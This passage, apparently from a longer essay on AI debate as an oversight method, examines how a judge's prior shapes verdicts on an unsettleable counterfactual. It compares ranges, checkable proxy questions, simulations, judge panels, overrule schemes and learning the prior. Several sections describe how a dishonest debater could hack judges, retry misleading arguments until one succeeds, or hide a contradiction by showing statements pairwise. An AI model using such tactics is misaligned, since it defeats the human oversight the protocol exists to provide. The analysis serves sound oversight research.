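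The main drawback appears when someone has to act. Suppose the agency pays the training provider $1,000 for each participant who would otherwise have been unemployed, and the provider claims the money for this woman. If the agency requires the provider to show that its claim is more probable than not, it refuses, because the probability could be as low as 0.4. If the agency instead minimizes the worst expected loss, counting a wrong payment and a wrong refusal as equally bad, it pays. Paying has an expected loss of at most $600, at a probability of 0.4, while refusing could have an expected loss of $1,000, at a probability of 1. Both rules are reasonable, and choosing between them decides the case just as choosing a prior would.

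The agency needs a rule like this only when the range includes values on both sides of its threshold. If the woman had work experience, her probability was at least 0.889, and the agency could pay regardless of anyone's prior.

A range also leaves out whatever an experienced caseworker knows but can't put into words. The judge could report a personal estimate alongside the range, such as "0.4 to 1, and I would say 0.52". A supervisor could then see that the evidence determined the range and that the 0.52 came from the judge. Developers could base the debaters' reward on the range alone.

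### Questions that someone can check

Developers can also replace the counterfactual with a question whose answer they can check, such as how much the course raises employment on average or what the next trial will find. They can then score the debaters' forecasts directly, without a judge. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Alice gives a 70% chance that the next trial will find a benefit of at least 15 points, and it does, she scores 0.09. If Bob gave it 40%, he scores 0.36.

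*Long range subjective probability* proposes something similar for experts on world politics. Rival schools of thought would negotiate bets on future events and stake their reputations on the results. For example, if one school gives an event a probability of 80% and another gives it 40%, and the event happens, the odds in favour of the first school should double. But no such bet is possible between Models A and B, because they agree on the probability of every trial result.

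The same study examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. A good record on checkable questions may therefore be some evidence of accuracy on harder questions about the same topic, but it is risky to assume that it carries over to other topics.

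How much is lost by changing the question depends on why someone asked it. An agency deciding whether to fund the course next year loses very little, because it mainly needs the average effect. But if a court has to decide whether the course cost a particular man his job, the new question is nearly useless, because Models A and B predict the same average benefit. In a class on forecasting that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said forecasting tournaments had shown how to measure and improve the accuracy of judgements about real events, but he thought they were still at least two-thirds short of a method that could guide policy precisely.

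People may also mistake the substitute question for the original. Courts that ask whether a relative risk is above 2 have replaced a question about one person with a question about two rates. The programme fails that test, so Bob would win every case, even if Model B were true and Alice were right every time.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI safety research. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. They measure something else, such as its answers on honesty tests, and then have to judge how relevant the results are. A judge has to make a similar judgement when a forecast about the next trial stands in for a claim about the woman, and the judge's prior can influence it.

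### Running the other history in a simulation

In a simulated world, experimenters can go back, change one event and see what happens. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used this idea in its FOCUS programme to look for better ways of working out how history would have gone if someone had acted differently on a particular date. Organisations make counterfactual claims whenever they review a failure and conclude that another method would have prevented it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* points out that researchers had rarely measured the accuracy of these claims, so there was little evidence that the lessons organisations drew were usually right.

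Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* says that IARPA wanted methods that guide people and teams through a series of considerations. To test the methods, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock, his colleague Barbara Mellers and some of the superforecasters formed a team to compete in an IARPA tournament on counterfactual forecasting.

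*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one team's method. Participants spent an hour learning one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and three hours learning the method. They then worked in groups of three for 12 hours over six days. Each group answered 18 questions, six on each of three counterfactual scenarios.

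Participants first studied what had actually happened and the range of likely outcomes. Each then wrote down a causal model with at least five factors, the direction and size of each factor's effect, and a forecast. Finally, the group discussed its disagreements and everyone revised their forecasts. A debate judge could follow the same steps. Writing down a causal model before hearing the arguments would let a supervisor see the judge's prior, though it would not make the prior better.

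Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts. The best way included everyone's initial forecast as well as the revised one, which improved the score by 0.0066 compared with weighting all members equally. This was unexpected, since more thought and discussion should usually make people more accurate. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about what actually happened worsened the score by 0.0019. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that people who predict actual history well are the ones to trust about the alternative.

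Another FOCUS team's method has five stages, from gathering information to making a forecast. The team developed five versions of it for five sets of questions, which McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) present as a sign of flexibility in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*. The five versions also suggest that a method may need adjusting for each new world, which is harder when nobody can check the answers.

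Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) ran a similar test on AI models in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory. A forecaster receives a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen later. The researchers copied the saved game, made one change and played on from there. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models gained from taking the change into account, by an average of between 0.013 and 0.062. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score hardly moved, so the wording alone probably didn't produce the response.

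The models were less accurate at long range. On ordinary yes-or-no questions about the unaltered games, their average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns ahead. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

In Pearl's terms, these are questions about doing, because the forecaster doesn't know how the original game ended. To ask a counterfactual question, experimenters would show the forecaster the original ending first. They would also have to decide which chance events stay the same in the second run, and that choice can change the answer. For example, a civilisation that won a battle by luck might or might not be equally lucky after a change of government.

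Developers could build a simulated job market in the same way and use it to train debaters and judges. They would know who would have found work without the course, so they could score every verdict. But they would also have to decide how many people the course harms. Suppose they build some worlds on Model A and the rest on Model B, and the trial's averages are the same in all of them. A system that sees only those averages gets the best expected Brier score by giving the average answer across the worlds:

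| Share of worlds built on Model A | Best answer for the probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.46 |

The last two answers match those of the judges who gave Model A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Training in the simulation would replace the judge's prior with the developers' prior.

Simulations are more useful for teaching general skills, such as noticing contradictions and stating ranges that are neither too wide nor too narrow. Those skills carry over to real cases only if they don't depend on features of the simulation. Lee and colleagues have some evidence that skills carry over for ordinary forecasts, because their rankings of 30 models correlated at 0.43 with rankings on a benchmark of real events. They also warn that Freeciv is simplified and that its computer players follow fixed rules, unlike human opponents. Nobody could calculate a similar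 correlation for counterfactuals that no evidence can settle, because there would be no real outcomes to score the models against.

### Several judges with different priors

A single judge's probability of 0.52 doesn't show how much of it came from the debate. A supervisor could find out more by giving the same debate to several judges with different priors. In the dispute about whether the woman had completed the course, dividing each judge's odds after seeing the certificate by their starting odds gives 20 for both judges. For Models A and B, the same calculation gives 1, so the debate contained no evidence about which model is true. The supervisor could report this ratio instead of a verdict, and readers could combine it with their own priors.

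The calculation requires judges who can state their probabilities before and after the debate, and who update them roughly according to Bayes' rule. Real judges would give noisier figures, so the supervisor would need a fair number of judges. The ratio can also depend on a judge's prior when the competing claims are broad theories, as in Gustafson's HIV example.

The judges' votes alone could be very misleading. Suppose four judges give Model A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They put the probability of necessity at 0.70, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.52, so they all rule for Alice, even though they have no decisive evidence. Adding a judge who gives Model A a probability of 0.9 would produce the first vote for Bob. Agreement is therefore informative only if the supervisor chose judges whose priors would otherwise have led them to different verdicts.

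If judges still disagree after a debate, that suggests the evidence may not settle the question. But the debate may also have been too short, a judge may have been stubborn, or there may be relevant evidence that neither debater found, as with the work histories before Alice looked for them. A supervisor could check by asking the judges what would change their minds and holding a second debate about that. If the judges still disagree and can't name anything that could be looked up, the supervisor has better reason to report that the question is not settled.

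A panel may also be harder to manipulate than a single judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. An argument that exploits one judge's assumptions may fail with judges who don't share them. For example, if a misleading argument has a 30% chance of fooling each judge independently, it fools a majority of three judges 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13% of the time.

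But adding judges doesn't help if they all have the same weakness, because an argument that fools one fools them all. Voudouris, Witte and Akata predicted this, and the panels of identical AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments mostly kept the belief assigned to the majority. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make more correlated errors than people do, which suggests that seven copies of one model may be little better than one judge.

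Training increases the risk of a jury being misled, because a debater can keep trying arguments until one works. If it tries 20 misleading arguments, each with an independent 13% chance of fooling a majority of a seven-judge jury, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury can withstand the worst claims a debater could find. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measured only average performance, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

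Someone still has to choose the panel. A panel of caseworkers might reach a different majority verdict on the woman's case than a panel of economists would, and the supervisor's prior could influence which panel seems suitable.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Another proposal is to keep the verdict from depending on any small set of the judge's answers, since the judge will sometimes be wrong. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob can choose a class of questions containing at most a fraction ε (say, 1%) of those a judge might face. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob's answer replaces the judge's.

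If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would still hold if any 1% of the judge's answers were wrong. This is much more demanding than having an argument the judge accepts. If she knows only the trial's averages, her case depends on the judge's answer to one question: how many people the course harms. Bob wins by including that question in his 1% and answering "nobody".

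The result is the same if they switch roles. Bob now has to show that the woman would probably have found work anyway, Alice answers that the course harms 30% of people, and Bob loses. A developer who ran the debate both ways would see that neither debater could defend their claim, and could return "not settled". If the woman had work experience, Alice could try to support the figures of 90% and 10% in several independent ways, such as the agency's records, tax records and employers' payrolls. Bob would then have to reject many more questions to defeat her.

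Bob's list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of him instead. Each of the judge's questions goes to the copy, which says whether to reject it. Developers reset the copy for each question so that its answers can't depend on earlier ones. They also test it on a sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than 1%.

That test depends on where the sample comes from. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer most debates towards the ones the judge gets wrong. For example, people rarely ask how many people a course secretly harms, but nearly every debate about Models A and B would end with a question like that. If developers sample from the questions that debates reach, they know what the sample looks like, but they may no longer have reason to think that only 1% of the answers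 are wrong.

An objection to the whole scheme is that developers can't measure ε without knowing the right answers. They would want to use debate on many questions that have no such answers, so they couldn't count the judge's mistakes. One reply is that more resources sometimes produce better answers, so developers could estimate how often the judge was wrong by comparing the judge's quick answers with those of a larger team of experts who had more time. They could also set ε by trial and error, raising it until debate stopped making progress on the tasks they cared about and then lowering it slightly.

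The comparison with experts would help with many questions, such as whether a long contract contains a contradiction. It would not help with the harmed share, because even a team that studied the trial's averages for a year would have only a prior. Trial and error would show how much overruling is possible before debates stop being useful, but not how often the judge is wrong. If the judge is wrong on 3% of questions and debates stop being useful above 2%, developers would choose a value too low to protect them.

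If Bob chooses his questions after hearing the topic, he might be able to reject every question about the woman, since they would be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Alice would then lose even with excellent evidence. If ε is too large for the topic, the rule makes every narrow claim look unsettled.

### Learning the background knowledge

These proposals all limit how much a prior matters, but Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, has suggested improving the prior itself, which he calls learning the prior. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, and describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The idea is to search for written background knowledge that people find plausible and that predicts the answers they can check. People then use this knowledge to answer questions they can't check.

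Call the background text Z. The data consist of questions x₁, x₂ and so on, with known answers y₁, y₂ and so on. The search looks for the Z that gives the highest value of:

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

P(Z) is how probable people think the text is before they see the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) is how probable they would consider each known answer if they took the text as true, and Σ sums this term over all the questions. There may be billions of questions, so developers would train AI models to imitate both kinds of human judgement.

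Barnes gives an example in which people want to label photographs of dogs but don't know the breeds. Every husky in their set of labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow. One possible text says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another says that a photograph shows a husky if the bottom half contains a lot of white. Both predict the labels equally well, so an ordinary neural network might learn to recognise snow and then fail on huskies on grass.

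People find the first text far more plausible. If they consider it 1,000 times as probable, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, and the search selects it. Ten independent photographs could reverse this if each were twice as probable under the text about white pixels, because their combined likelihood ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, just over 1,000. People then use the chosen text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate those labels. The model therefore doesn't have to generalize from snow to dogs on grass without human labels.

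A long background text could help a system whose evidence consists of many small indications, none of which would convince a judge in a short debate. The text could include all of these indications and what they imply together. Barnes suggests that debate could help people find the relevant parts of a text too long to read. The judge's answer would then reflect far more evidence than the judge could take in during one debate.

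The formula would not help us choose between Models A and B, because its sum is the same for both, however much data there is. The search can select one over the other only because people find it more plausible.

Selecting a single text could make matters worse. The judges who give Model A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 both find it more plausible than Model B, so a search based on either judge's opinions would select Model A and answer 0.4. Discarding Model B would make the judge who started at 0.8 rule for Bob instead of Alice. Barnes avoids this by letting Z describe a range of hypotheses with their probabilities. She explains that the method can then give the same result as a Bayesian who started with the human prior and updated on all the data. If the data provide no evidence on a question, that result is still the human prior.

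Judging the plausibility of a long text is also difficult. If a text contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is only about 0.00004. In real texts, the statements depend on one another, and people can't keep track of how a thousand of them fit together. Checking a few at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a text contains three statements about the roll of a four-sided die: the result is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Any two of these statements have a one in four chance of both being true, but all three can't be true together. A dishonest debater could defend the text by showing the judge one pair at a time.

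Better methods for judging long texts might solve that problem, but people would still have to say which of two equally successful accounts is more plausible. If two groups differed about this as little as the two judges do, and their texts recorded their probabilities accurately, the resulting systems would still reach opposite verdicts about the woman.
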